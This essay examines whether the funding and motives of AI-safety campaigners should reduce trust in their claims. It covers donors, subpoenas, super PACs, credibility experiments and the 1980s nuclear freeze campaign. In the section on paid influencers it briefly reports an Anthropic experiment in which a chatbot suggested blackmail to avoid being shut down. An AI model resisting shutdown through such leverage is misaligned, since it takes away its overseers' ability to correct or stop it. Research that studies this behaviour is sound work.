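Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The phrase is exaggerated, but a small number of donors did pay for much of the early work on existential risk. Weiss-Blatt calculated in Techdirt that organisations linked to effective altruism had spent half a billion dollars on such work since 2014. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By her account, the foundation supplied more than 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds. Weiss-Blatt's total excludes grants for work on jobs, privacy or fairness.

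The money also helped people start careers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how a decade of grants produced staff for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A politician might therefore hear the same warning from a researcher, an advocacy group and her own policy adviser without knowing that one foundation had supported all three. If she treated their opinions as independent, she would give the warning too much weight.

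Weiss-Blatt documents how much the donors gave, but that doesn't show that they bought anyone's opinion. Foundations usually give money to people who already share their concerns, as environmental foundations do. To show that funding had changed what people said, critics would need to find a researcher who altered a conclusion to please a donor, or a group that lost its grant for disagreeing. The grants also can't explain why the electricians' neighbours in Ohio dislike data centres, or why 1,386 employees of AI companies signed a statement about slowing down the work they are paid to do.

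The sums are also smaller than they sound. Half a billion dollars over about a decade is roughly $50 million a year, and much of it paid for research. By comparison, the industry's largest political network said it raised $125 million in six months.

Some of the donors also have a financial interest in AI. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, both invested in Anthropic in its early days, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. A rule that burdened only Anthropic's competitors would probably raise the value of the donors' shares, while a pause would probably lower it by stopping the company from training better models. The suspicion that donors are protecting their investment therefore makes little sense when applied to PauseAI's main demand, but more sense when applied to a group that asks for mild rules.

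Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, has a worry of this milder kind. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates are not trying to help AI companies, but that many risk becoming "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. This is hard to check because it concerns proposals that nobody made. Advocates attacked Anthropic within days of the bill's leak, which is some evidence against his worry.

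### OpenAI's subpoenas and the search for hidden backers

OpenAI has suspected a competitor of backing some of its critics. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival AI business, sued it over its plan to change from a nonprofit into a more conventional company. In 2025 OpenAI used that case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In American civil cases, lawyers for either side can usually issue one without persuading a judge that the recipient has done anything wrong.

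Calvin made Encode's subpoena public in October 2025. He said a sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, which Encode supported. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, so it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking money from Musk. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had used legal threats to pressure supporters of SB 53.

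A party to a lawsuit can fairly ask whether its opponent is funding a group that intervenes in the case, but messages to legislators about a California safety law are much less relevant to that question. A small nonprofit can also spend a large part of its budget on lawyers just to answer a demand for them. The breadth of OpenAI's demands made them look like intimidation, though that does not prove OpenAI intended them that way. OpenAI did not publicly establish that Musk was directing the nonprofits.

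Musk's links to the Future of Life Institute are better documented. He gave $10 million to launch its work in 2015, and his foundation provided 3.5 million of its 4 million euros in 2021, according to Weiss-Blatt. He signed its pause letter in March 2023 and set up his own AI company, xAI, the same month. It is reasonable to suspect he wanted time to catch up, but he had been warning about AI and giving money to the cause for years before he had an AI company to protect, and thousands of people who did not own AI companies also signed the letter.

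Similar reasoning applies to suspicions that foreign governments encourage opposition to data centres. The fact that China would benefit if American companies built fewer of them doesn't show that it is behind the opposition. Evidence of foreign support would be something like a payment to a campaign group, or social media accounts that investigators had traced to a government. American law requires people who do political work on behalf of a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, so secret backing could be a crime. Such a payment would be a reason to question the motives of the group that took it, but little reason to doubt residents who complained about their electricity bills.

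### Super PACs on both sides

The opponents of regulation have their own bootleggers. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, favours lighter rules than the safety groups do. It consists of a super PAC and several affiliates. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, but it cannot give them money or coordinate its spending with them, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. According to NOTUS, Leading the Future's main donors in 2025 included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Andreessen's firm and the AI search company Perplexity. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had just added $25 million. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's leaders, told CNBC that lawmakers urgently needed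 to get the structure of regulation right.

Public First, a network led by former congressmen, is on the other side. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit is tied to three super PACs. Brad Carson, a co-founder of the network, said of AI models that "you can't just release them into the wild with no government concern". According to WYSU (2026), Anthropic said the nonprofit opposes federal attempts to freeze state rules without adequate safeguards to replace them.

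Both networks can keep some of their donors secret. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can take part in politics without publishing its donors, as Citation Needed explains. If such a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the official filing can name the nonprofit without naming its donors. The public knows about Anthropic's gift because Anthropic announced it. Leading the Future has a similar disclosure gap. It said that it and its affiliates, some of them nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the super PAC itself reported only about $50 million for that year, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*.

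*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published by the news site The Intercept, examined the spending, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises its findings. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York. One side spent money to promote him and the other to stop him, and he lost. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Such routing can make it harder for the public to see where money came from or who finally received it.

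An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), allows a rough comparison of the two sides' election spending. By 22 June 2026 it had counted $26.3 million spent by Leading the Future and $1.9 million by Meta on the industry side, and $18.9 million by Public First on the safety side. The safety side had spent less, but it still had substantial funding.

Particle.news reports that both networks' advertisements mostly concern subjects such as immigration, Trump and health care rather than AI. A voter who sees one would be unlikely to guess that the sponsor chose the candidate for their views on AI regulation. Both networks' advertising therefore comes closer to a pretext than most of the data-centre campaigning that Ng complains about. It also did not reliably work. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost, according to Stan (2026),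 in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

If Anthropic's donation is a reason to suspect safety campaigners, the donations from Andreessen and Brockman are also a reason to suspect their opponents. Leading the Future's backers have an ordinary commercial interest, since they want lighter rules for businesses they own or run. Anthropic, by contrast, says it wants stricter rules for companies like itself, and critics use the charge of regulatory capture to explain why a company would want that. How much either interest should reduce trust in the campaigns' claims is a separate question.

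### Paid influencers

Safety groups also pay people to make videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it began a digital media programme in 2025 and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators on condition that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society. Videos about jobs counted towards the 60%, and one fellow relied mainly on them.

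Sponsorship does not reliably show what the recipient believes. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Green told the newspaper that he takes a range of views seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone.

Audiences can distort a message as much as sponsors do. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail he found deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

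Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reports that new political groups with technology-industry money are also spending hundreds of millions of dollars to influence voters' views on AI rules. Disclosure rules are weak for anyone who pays influencers to do this. American consumer-protection rules expect influencers to tell viewers when a company has paid them to promote a product, but federal election rules do not require them to say when a political committee has paid for a post on their own account. A super PAC must report the payment, but if it hires an agency, the filing may name only the agency.

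## When a suspected motive is a reason for doubt, and what experiments show

A campaigner's donors or hidden priorities can be a good reason to doubt the claims that listeners have to take her word for, but no reason to doubt the rest.

### Arguments and testimony

Suppose a campaigner tells a town meeting that a planned data centre will use 300,000 gallons of water a day, that residents already use 500,000, and that the town's wells can supply only 700,000. Residents can check these figures in the developer's permit application and the water company's records. If the figures are right, the town will be 100,000 gallons a day short, even if the campaigner secretly works for a rival developer.

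Suppose she adds that an engineer told her privately that the data centre will really use twice as much. This is testimony, meaning that listeners have only her word for it. Her motive matters because someone who would profit from stopping the project might say this even if no engineer had told her so.

Logic textbooks often treat an ad hominem attack, which targets the speaker rather than the argument, as a fallacy. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues point out in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018) that such an attack is a fallacy only if the speaker's character is irrelevant to the issue. Misconduct or a conflict of interest may well be relevant to a scientist's claims, since few people can repeat the research themselves.

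Whether a claim can be checked also depends on the listener. A hydrologist could test the campaigner's figures for the wells, but most of her neighbours would have to trust somebody. Even people who can check every fact may have to trust the speaker's selection of facts. A campaigner could accurately describe three studies that found harm and leave out seven that found none. A motive is therefore a reason to look for omitted evidence, even when everything the speaker says is true.

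### How far a motive should lower belief

How much a motive matters depends on how often the speaker would make such a claim if it were false. Suppose a listener gives each of 1,000 claims a 20% chance of being true, so that about 200 are true and 800 are false. If a neutral expert asserts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, she asserts 180 true claims and 80 false ones. Since 69% of those 260 claims are true, hearing her assert one should raise the listener's belief in it from 20% to 69%.

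A second expert has a motive to make such claims. He also asserts 90% of the true ones, but he asserts 60% of the false ones. That makes 180 true claims and 480 false ones, so only 27% of what he asserts is true. Since 20% of all the claims are true, his assertion is only weak evidence for a claim.

If his motive were so strong that he also asserted 90% of the false claims, he would be equally likely to assert a true claim and a false one, so the listener should stay at 20% and not go below it. A motive can cancel the support that testimony would have given, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. People overcorrect when they learn that a company paid for a report and conclude that the opposite of what it says must be true.

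The hard part is estimating the 60%. A critic who reveals that a researcher has a grant has identified a motive but hasn't shown how often it leads her to say false things. Her record would be better evidence, especially any occasions when she reported results her funders disliked. It also matters what she would lose if someone caught her saying something false.

Some motives also come from believing the claim. If a person becomes convinced that AI could cause extinction and then takes a job campaigning about it, her salary depends on the warning, but she would not have applied without already being convinced. Her salary might make her slow to change her mind later, so it is a better reason to doubt that she has kept up with new evidence than to doubt her original judgement.

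Some speakers have a motive to keep quiet. Suppose an expert would lose money if people believed his claims, so he asserts only 50% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. He then asserts 100 true claims and 16 false ones. He speaks up much less often than the neutral expert, but 86% of what he asserts is true. This is why a statement against the speaker's own interests can be more convincing than a neutral one. But the listener has to know whether the claim helps or hurts the speaker. Critics and investors disagree about whether frightening people helps or hurts an AI company, so they also disagree about whether its chief executive's warnings count as statements against interest.

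### Agreement among several speakers

Several speakers with motives can be as convincing as a neutral one if they reached their conclusions separately. The expert with a motive is 1.5 times as likely to assert a true claim as a false one (90% against 60%), so each speaker who asserts the claim multiplies the listener's odds that it is true by 1.5. Five speakers multiply the odds by about 7.6, raising them from one to four to roughly 1.9 to one, a probability of about 65%. One neutral expert, who multiplies the odds by nine, is still slightly more convincing than all five.

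This calculation only works if the five judged the evidence independently. If four of them are repeating what the fifth said, they add no evidence, and belief should stay at 27%. Speakers who share a donor or an employer usually add some evidence, but less than independent speakers would, because the same pressure could have misled them all.

According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, people become more confident about a matter of fact when someone unlike them agrees. Similar people may have learned the same faulty information, or may agree because they like each other. A broad coalition might therefore seem strong evidence for its members' claims, since bishops, electricians and computer scientists have little in common.

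However, the members of a coalition often support the same policy for different reasons. Suppose a teachers' union, a church and an AI researcher all call for a pause. The union is worried about jobs, the church about human dignity and the researcher about extinction. A voter who wants to know whether AI could cause extinction has heard only the researcher's view on that question. The union and the church have said nothing about extinction and may not believe AI could cause it.

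Their support can still strengthen the case for the policy. Suppose the three warn of unrelated dangers, each of which would justify a pause by itself, and each person has a 30% chance of being right. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so there is about a 66% chance that at least one good reason for a pause exists. The chance that the researcher is right about extinction is still 30%. So a long list of signatures on a pause letter can be a fair reason to take a pause seriously, even if it is a poor reason to believe any particular warning in the letter.

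### Speakers who surprise their audience

Psychologists have tested whether people treat interested speakers in roughly this way. An early experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) involved a criminal, who would presumably prefer weak police. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* reports that he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) looked more closely at what listeners infer. Wood's master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), describes the design. Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the drastic change. Some participants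 learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

The lawyer was less persuasive when his background or his audience could explain what he said. When he was a former ally of environmentalists and took their side, participants thought he was sincere but that his commitments had biased his view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When he told an audience of environmentalists what they wanted to hear, though, participants thought he was insincere, which the researchers called a reporting bias.

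The same distinction applies to accusations about AI campaigners' motives. Critics who say that campaigners use pretexts are alleging a reporting bias, and critics who say that ideology drives them are alleging a knowledge bias. A campaigner can answer the first accusation by proving that she means what she says, but that doesn't answer the second. In the experiment, the lawyer was less persuasive even when people thought he was honest.

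Wood then tested the effect on people who disagreed with the speaker. In her experiment, 288 female students read two interviews with a fictional student called Jim, who argued against their own position on whether to restrict pornography on campus. Some already knew he was strongly for or against free speech, so they either expected his position or were surprised by it. He was more persuasive and seemed less biased when he surprised them. However, the overall effect on opinion was only marginally significant, and he did not reliably persuade more people when he surprised them than when they knew nothing about his views on free speech. Going against expectations may mostly keep a speaker from losing persuasiveness by seeming biased, rather than make them more persuasive than someone whose views are unknown.

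Wood's participants also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them than when they knew nothing about him. She suggests they had found an easier way to judge his message than thinking about its content. If she is right, people may check a claim less carefully when it goes against the speaker's interest, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a well-informed public.

### Accusations of a conflict of interest

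In politics, listeners often hear about a speaker's interest from an opponent. Barnes and colleagues measured how much damage such information does compared with other criticism. They ran an experiment on 439 American college students, then repeated it with 199 adults from 39 states. Participants read 12 scientific claims that were invented or obscure, so that nobody would have firm views about them. One claim was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

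Six of the claims appeared alone, and the other six came with one sentence of criticism. For the foot powder, the criticism might be that the study had no control group, or that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for more than eight years. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared ratings of the criticized claims with ratings from people who had seen the same claims without criticism.

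| Criticism | Drop among students (points) | Drop among adults (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
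| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four criticisms did about equal damage, and the differences between them could be due to chance. A conflict of interest therefore hurt a claim about as much as evidence that the scientist had made up the data. The last two criticisms had no reliable effect.

That seems excessive, because fabrication destroys the evidence a study provides, while a consulting fee only makes it less trustworthy. Participants also cared surprisingly little about competence. A sloppy scientist, like a biased one, is more likely to publish something false, so both criticisms should have lowered belief.

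But the experiment does not show that people ignore good arguments once they suspect a motive. Participants could not look at the foot powder study, so they had to take both the claim and the criticism on trust. They also had no prior opinions on the subject, whereas many people already have a view of AI. The researchers presented the consulting fee as a fact, while accusations about motives usually come from opponents and may be guesses. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Barnes and his co-authors asked for studies to test the effect with different methods.

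### Accusers with interests of their own

An accusation about motives often rests on the accuser's word too, and the accuser may have something to gain, so reasonable listeners would give less weight to what both sides say. For example, an investor who accuses campaigners of serving a rival company may own shares in firms that regulation would hurt.

van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, tested whether people discount a critic who has an interest. They ran three experiments in Australia, with 105 psychology students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the general public. In the student experiment, each person read 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another expert called it debatable. In half of the articles, the critic had a financial or professional stake, such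 as a job with a company that makes weight-loss pills. The researchers also varied whether the critic worked in the relevant field.

Students believed the original claim more when the critic had a stake in the dispute. The paper is inconsistent about whether they also trusted the original scientist more. It reports average trust of 6.32 out of 10 when the critic had such a stake and 6.05 otherwise, a small but statistically significant difference, yet its summary reports no such effect. The other two groups hardly responded to the critic's interests. All three groups trusted the original scientist more when the critic came from a different field.

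These results look very different from those of the foot powder study, perhaps because of how participants learned about the interest. Barnes and colleagues devoted a whole sentence to it, while van Antwerpen and colleagues mentioned it only as part of the critic's job description. People may take a conflict of interest into account when someone points it out but overlook it when they have to notice it themselves. If so, the side that accuses first has an advantage, because listeners will discount what its opponent says but overlook the accuser's own conflict of interest.

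A vested interest may also reduce the value of expertise. Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, discuss earlier studies in which experts were no better than other people at correcting misinformation. They suspected that this was because most of the experts had a vested interest in the correction. An engineer from an AI company who corrects a false figure about water use could have the same problem, even if she knows more about the subject than her audience does.

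### When listeners overlook a motive

People are more forgiving of a speaker's ulterior motive when they already agree with him. PsyPost's *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective when they reinforce a person's prior attitude* describes experiments in which people heard opinions, including some about Lenovo laptops, from speakers with ulterior motives. Listeners who disagreed with the speaker held the motive against him, while those who already shared his opinion noticed that he was trying to persuade them but did not let this affect their judgement of him.

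This limits what an accusation about motives can achieve. Someone who already opposes a data centre may not care who paid for a leaflet against it, while a supporter may find the same information decisive. The accusation would then do more to strengthen existing opinions than to change them. It might have the most effect on undecided people, like the participants who read about foot powder.

Listeners also pay more attention to arguments when the subject matters to them. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students a message containing either two or six arguments, from either a likable or an unlikable speaker. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their minds more when they read six arguments than two, and it made no difference whether they liked the speaker. The study tested likability rather than suspected motives, so it is only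 indirect evidence about how people respond to accusations of ulterior motives. Still, it suggests that people who will live beside a data centre may care less about who funds a campaign than people who see a short clip about it online.

Distrust can also wear off. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), people at first discounted articles from sources they considered untrustworthy. Later they tended to remember what an article had said without connecting it with its source, and their scepticism faded. One article, attributed to either a medical journal or a popular magazine, argued that shops should be able to sell antihistamines without a prescription. A voter could similarly reject a claim about AI because of who made it, then repeat it a month later without remembering where she heard it. Experiments such as the one by Barnes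 and colleagues, which measure opinions straight after an accusation, may therefore overstate its lasting effect.

### Scientists who call for policies

Many AI researchers worry that they will lose credibility as scientists if they campaign. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University studied the same worry among climate scientists. In the summer of 2014, they showed Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and a single post from his Facebook page, as one of the team recounts in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

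Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the 1,235 participants found Wilson just as credible when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. His credibility fell only when he supported building new nuclear power plants. So participants did not object to advocacy in general, but they may have trusted him less because many of them disliked that policy.

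*Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned his colleagues not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything without considering the consequences. His caution is sensible, because participants read one post by a stranger whom nobody accused of anything, while a real scientist who campaigns for years will acquire opponents who make accusations.

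A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), found that the effect depends on the topic. It surveyed 2,453 Americans about a scientist who gave only information, made an uncontroversial recommendation or made a controversial one. *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019) fixed errors in the data, which changed some figures but not the conclusions. Compared with giving only information, a controversial recommendation about flu lowered the scientist's credibility (a coefficient of −0.38), while one about severe weather raised it (0.26). For climate change there was practically no difference (−0.01).

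The motives people inferred were part of the explanation. The scientist's recommendation affected how much they thought he wanted to serve the public and how much they thought he wanted to persuade it, and these impressions affected his credibility. People inferred these motives even though no critic had suggested any.

An AI researcher who calls for safety tests might therefore lose no credibility, while one who calls for a pause might lose some among people who oppose a pause. Neither study asked about AI, so this is a guess from their results on flu and climate change. Still, those results suggest that researchers have no general reason to stay silent about policy.

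### Messages about AI's environmental impact

One recent experiment did vary the source of a message about AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI could cut energy use in buildings. The other two warned that AI could use as much electricity as whole countries, and said that adding it to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does in a year. Half of the texts attributed the information to a scientist and half to a news article.

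Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). People who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive texts raised ratings by about 21 points and the negative ones lowered them by about 29. The source hardly mattered, since the negative text lowered ratings by 28 points when it cited a scientist and by 30 when it cited the news. Of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the source made a reliable difference only to how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

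The negative texts also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about five points on a similar scale. They made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although the texts discussed only energy. Environmental campaigning may therefore make people warier of AI as a whole, but the survey measured attitudes only a few minutes after people read the texts.

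Sources may still matter in debates about AI. Neither the scientist nor the journalist had an obvious interest in the subject, so participants had little reason to trust one much less than the other. A text from an oil company or a rival AI developer might have produced a different result.

None of these experiments randomly exposed people to an accusation about AI campaigners' motives, so they don't directly estimate how much such an accusation harms the campaigners. A suitable experiment would show everyone a warning about AI and tell a random half that the speaker's employer would profit from regulation. Some participants would get the relevant documents so they could check the warning, and others would have to take the speaker's word for it. If people treat arguments and testimony differently, as they should, the accusation would do much more damage to the warning that participants couldn't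 check.

### Whether disclosure helps

Campaigners who expect their motives to be questioned can disclose their interest first. Trial lawyers call this tactic "stealing thunder". Kipling Williams, a psychologist at Purdue University, explained in Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005) that a defence lawyer can weaken the worst piece of evidence against a client by mentioning it before the prosecution does.

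Scientists can also benefit from admitting their weaknesses. In two studies with 702 participants in total, *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) found that researchers seemed more trustworthy and credible when they criticised their own work and said they intended to do better. Such admissions resemble statements against interest, since researchers would normally rather hide their mistakes.

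Neither case is quite the same as a campaigner naming her donors, because she still has the money after disclosing it, whereas a researcher who admits a mistake shows that she is willing to correct it. The lawyer in the river experiment is a closer comparison in that participants knew about his background before they read his speech. They still discounted what he said, but they had learned about his background from the researchers, so he got no credit for candour.

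In the earlier example, the listener should believe the second expert less if he discloses his motive than if he successfully hides it. If she mistakes him for a neutral expert, she will believe his claim with 69% confidence. If he discloses his motive, she should believe it with only 27% confidence. If an opponent exposes the motive instead, she also learns that he concealed it. She might then decide that he would assert 80% of false claims rather than 60%, which would lower her confidence to 22%. Disclosure prevents the drop from 27% to 22%, but not the much larger drop from 69% to 27%.

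An audience that gives too much credit for candour can therefore end up worse informed. Suppose the expert's admission of his interest wins listeners over, and their confidence in his claims returns to 69%. He is just as likely as before to assert something false, so the disclosure has misled them. Campaigners and companies both have reason to hope for this reaction, and listeners should still count an admitted interest as a reason for doubt.

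Disclosing a priority is different from disclosing a payment. Holly Elmore's openness about her main fear lets PauseAI's allies decide whether they still want to work with her, but it is not evidence of whether she is right about extinction.

Campaigners can do more to protect a claim by giving listeners a way to check it. That may be why, in the Engagious tests, the story of the Hugging Face break-in worked better on conservatives than executives' warnings did. Listeners can read what investigators found about the break-in, but they have to guess why a chief executive would warn them about his own product.

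## The nuclear freeze and the charge of Soviet influence

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons at the same time, so its demand resembled a conditional pause on AI. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to create the movement. Experiments can measure how people react a few minutes after hearing an accusation, but the freeze campaign faced this one for months. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) later reported how much of Reagan's claim was true.

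### Randall Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, started out as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on a nuclear test ban had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. She wondered why they had not compromised on five, according to a book extract from Macmillan.

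By 1979 some American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviets did. Forsberg told them that if they asked both countries to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", as Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Her April 1980 *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Each could keep the weapons it already had. Forsberg explained in TIME's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral" to get people involved.

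The ban was complete partly to make cheating easier to detect. If a treaty allows some new missiles, inspectors have to tell the legal ones from the illegal ones, but under a total ban any new missile is a violation. Forsberg's *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* proposed checking compliance with both satellites and on-site inspections. The Texas Observer (1982) reported that satellites, radar and seismic sensors could check much of a freeze, but that experts disagreed about warhead production. The New Republic thought this would be extremely hard to check without on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had consistently opposed. Its editorial appeared in Reader's Digest beside John Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* (1982), which became central to the charge of Soviet influence.

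The New Republic also argued that a freeze would be dangerous even if nobody cheated, because Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American missiles on land and a freeze would prevent the United States from replacing its ageing bombers. A country can deter an attack only if enough of its weapons would survive one. Forsberg thought the two arsenals were already about equal. She thought the real danger was new weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles, because a country that feared losing its missiles might launch them on a false alarm.

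People could support the freeze without settling that dispute or agreeing on much else. Arms-control experts could treat it as a step towards a treaty on reductions, and pacifists as a step towards abolition. Doctors warned that they could do little for the victims of a nuclear war, churches objected on moral grounds to weapons that would kill millions of civilians, and many union leaders wanted the money spent on public services instead. According to Arms Control Association (2010), nearly all peace groups supported the freeze, as did mainstream religious, professional and labour organisations.

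### The quarrel over the June 1982 rally

On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, an estimated 500,000 to one million people protested in New York's Central Park. It was the largest political demonstration the country had seen. The coalition that organized the rally was separate from the freeze campaign, although many groups belonged to both.

The rally almost didn't happen. According to the historian Vincent Intondi, whose account is summarised by NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, some organisers wanted it to address only nuclear disarmament, while others wanted it to oppose racism and other forms of militarism too. The second group eventually won. The Nation's *Why the Spirit of June 12, 1982, Matters* describes how the committee also argued about how directly to criticise American intervention abroad and how to bring more people of colour into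 its leadership.

The speeches reflected the outcome. Coretta Scott King, the civil rights leader, told the crowd that there could be no peace without justice. Many speakers linked the cost of the arms race to cuts in social services and a shortage of jobs. Placards read "U.S. Out of El Salvador" and "Houses Not Bomb Shelters". Barron mentions a Jobs for Peace campaign that wanted to move money from defence to welfare.

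Talking about jobs gave unions and poorer families a reason to care about missiles, but it also added a demand that some supporters of a freeze would reject. The freeze did not specify how the government should use any savings, so someone who wanted to spend them on tanks could support it. In The Daily Tar Heel (1982), Ted Johnson, a student in a local disarmament coalition in North Carolina, accused politicians of trying to co-opt the movement by cutting nuclear spending to pay for conventional warfare. He also called for an end to American intervention in the Third World and wrote that the United States could be the first to disarm. Forsberg had made her proposal bilateral to avoid demanding unilateral disarmament, but a voter who read Johnson's article could easily have thought the movement still wanted it.

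The size of the crowd does not show that the broader programme was a good idea, because nobody knows how many people would have come to a narrower rally. But the freeze campaign could still ask the wider public a simpler question than the one raised at the rally. Thomas Rochon and David Meyer, who study protest movements, edited a 1997 book that analyses the freeze movement as a coalition and includes Cortright and Pagnucco's *Transnational Activism in the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign*. That approach suits the rally because its speakers had different aims.

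### Reagan's charge and the Reader's Digest article

In October 1982 Reagan told an audience in Columbus, Ohio, that the freeze movement had been the work of "some who want the weakening of America" who were manipulating sincere people. At a press conference on 11 November, a reporter asked him for evidence of foreign involvement. Reagan said there was plenty, and that foreign agents had been sent to "help instigate and help create and keep such a movement going". He also said that the overwhelming majority of those involved were sincere; his full answer is in the White House papers in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982).

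He therefore claimed that ordinary supporters were honest about their motives but that someone else had led them into the campaign. In the same answer he argued that the Soviets were ahead and that a freeze would therefore weaken the American position in talks on reductions. That argument did not depend on who had started the movement.

The next day his spokesman, Larry Speakes, listed the evidence, which included State Department reports, a House committee report and several magazine articles, two of them from Reader's Digest. A television reporter found that the government documents on the list did not mention Soviet involvement in the American freeze movement. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said that no intelligence agency had ever suggested to him that the Soviets were behind the movement.

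The most specific claims came from Barron, a senior editor at Reader's Digest. He wrote that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, called for a freeze on 23 February 1981 and that the American campaign held its first national conference less than a month later. Two Soviet guests attended, including Yuri Kapralov, officially a diplomat, whom Barron identified as an officer of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Barron concluded that the KGB had "helped organize and inaugurate" the campaign. He also pointed out that Terry Provance, a prominent supporter of the freeze, had attended the founding meeting of the US Peace Council, a pro-Soviet group.

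Forsberg answered these points in *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* in The Christian Science Monitor. She had published her proposal ten months before Brezhnev's speech, and planning for the conference had begun in September 1980. The two Soviet guests gave a short public talk about how Moscow might respond. They were unenthusiastic about the freeze and wanted the United States to ratify the existing SALT II arms treaty instead. Provance had gone to the other meeting for two hours to make sure his own organisation was not involved.

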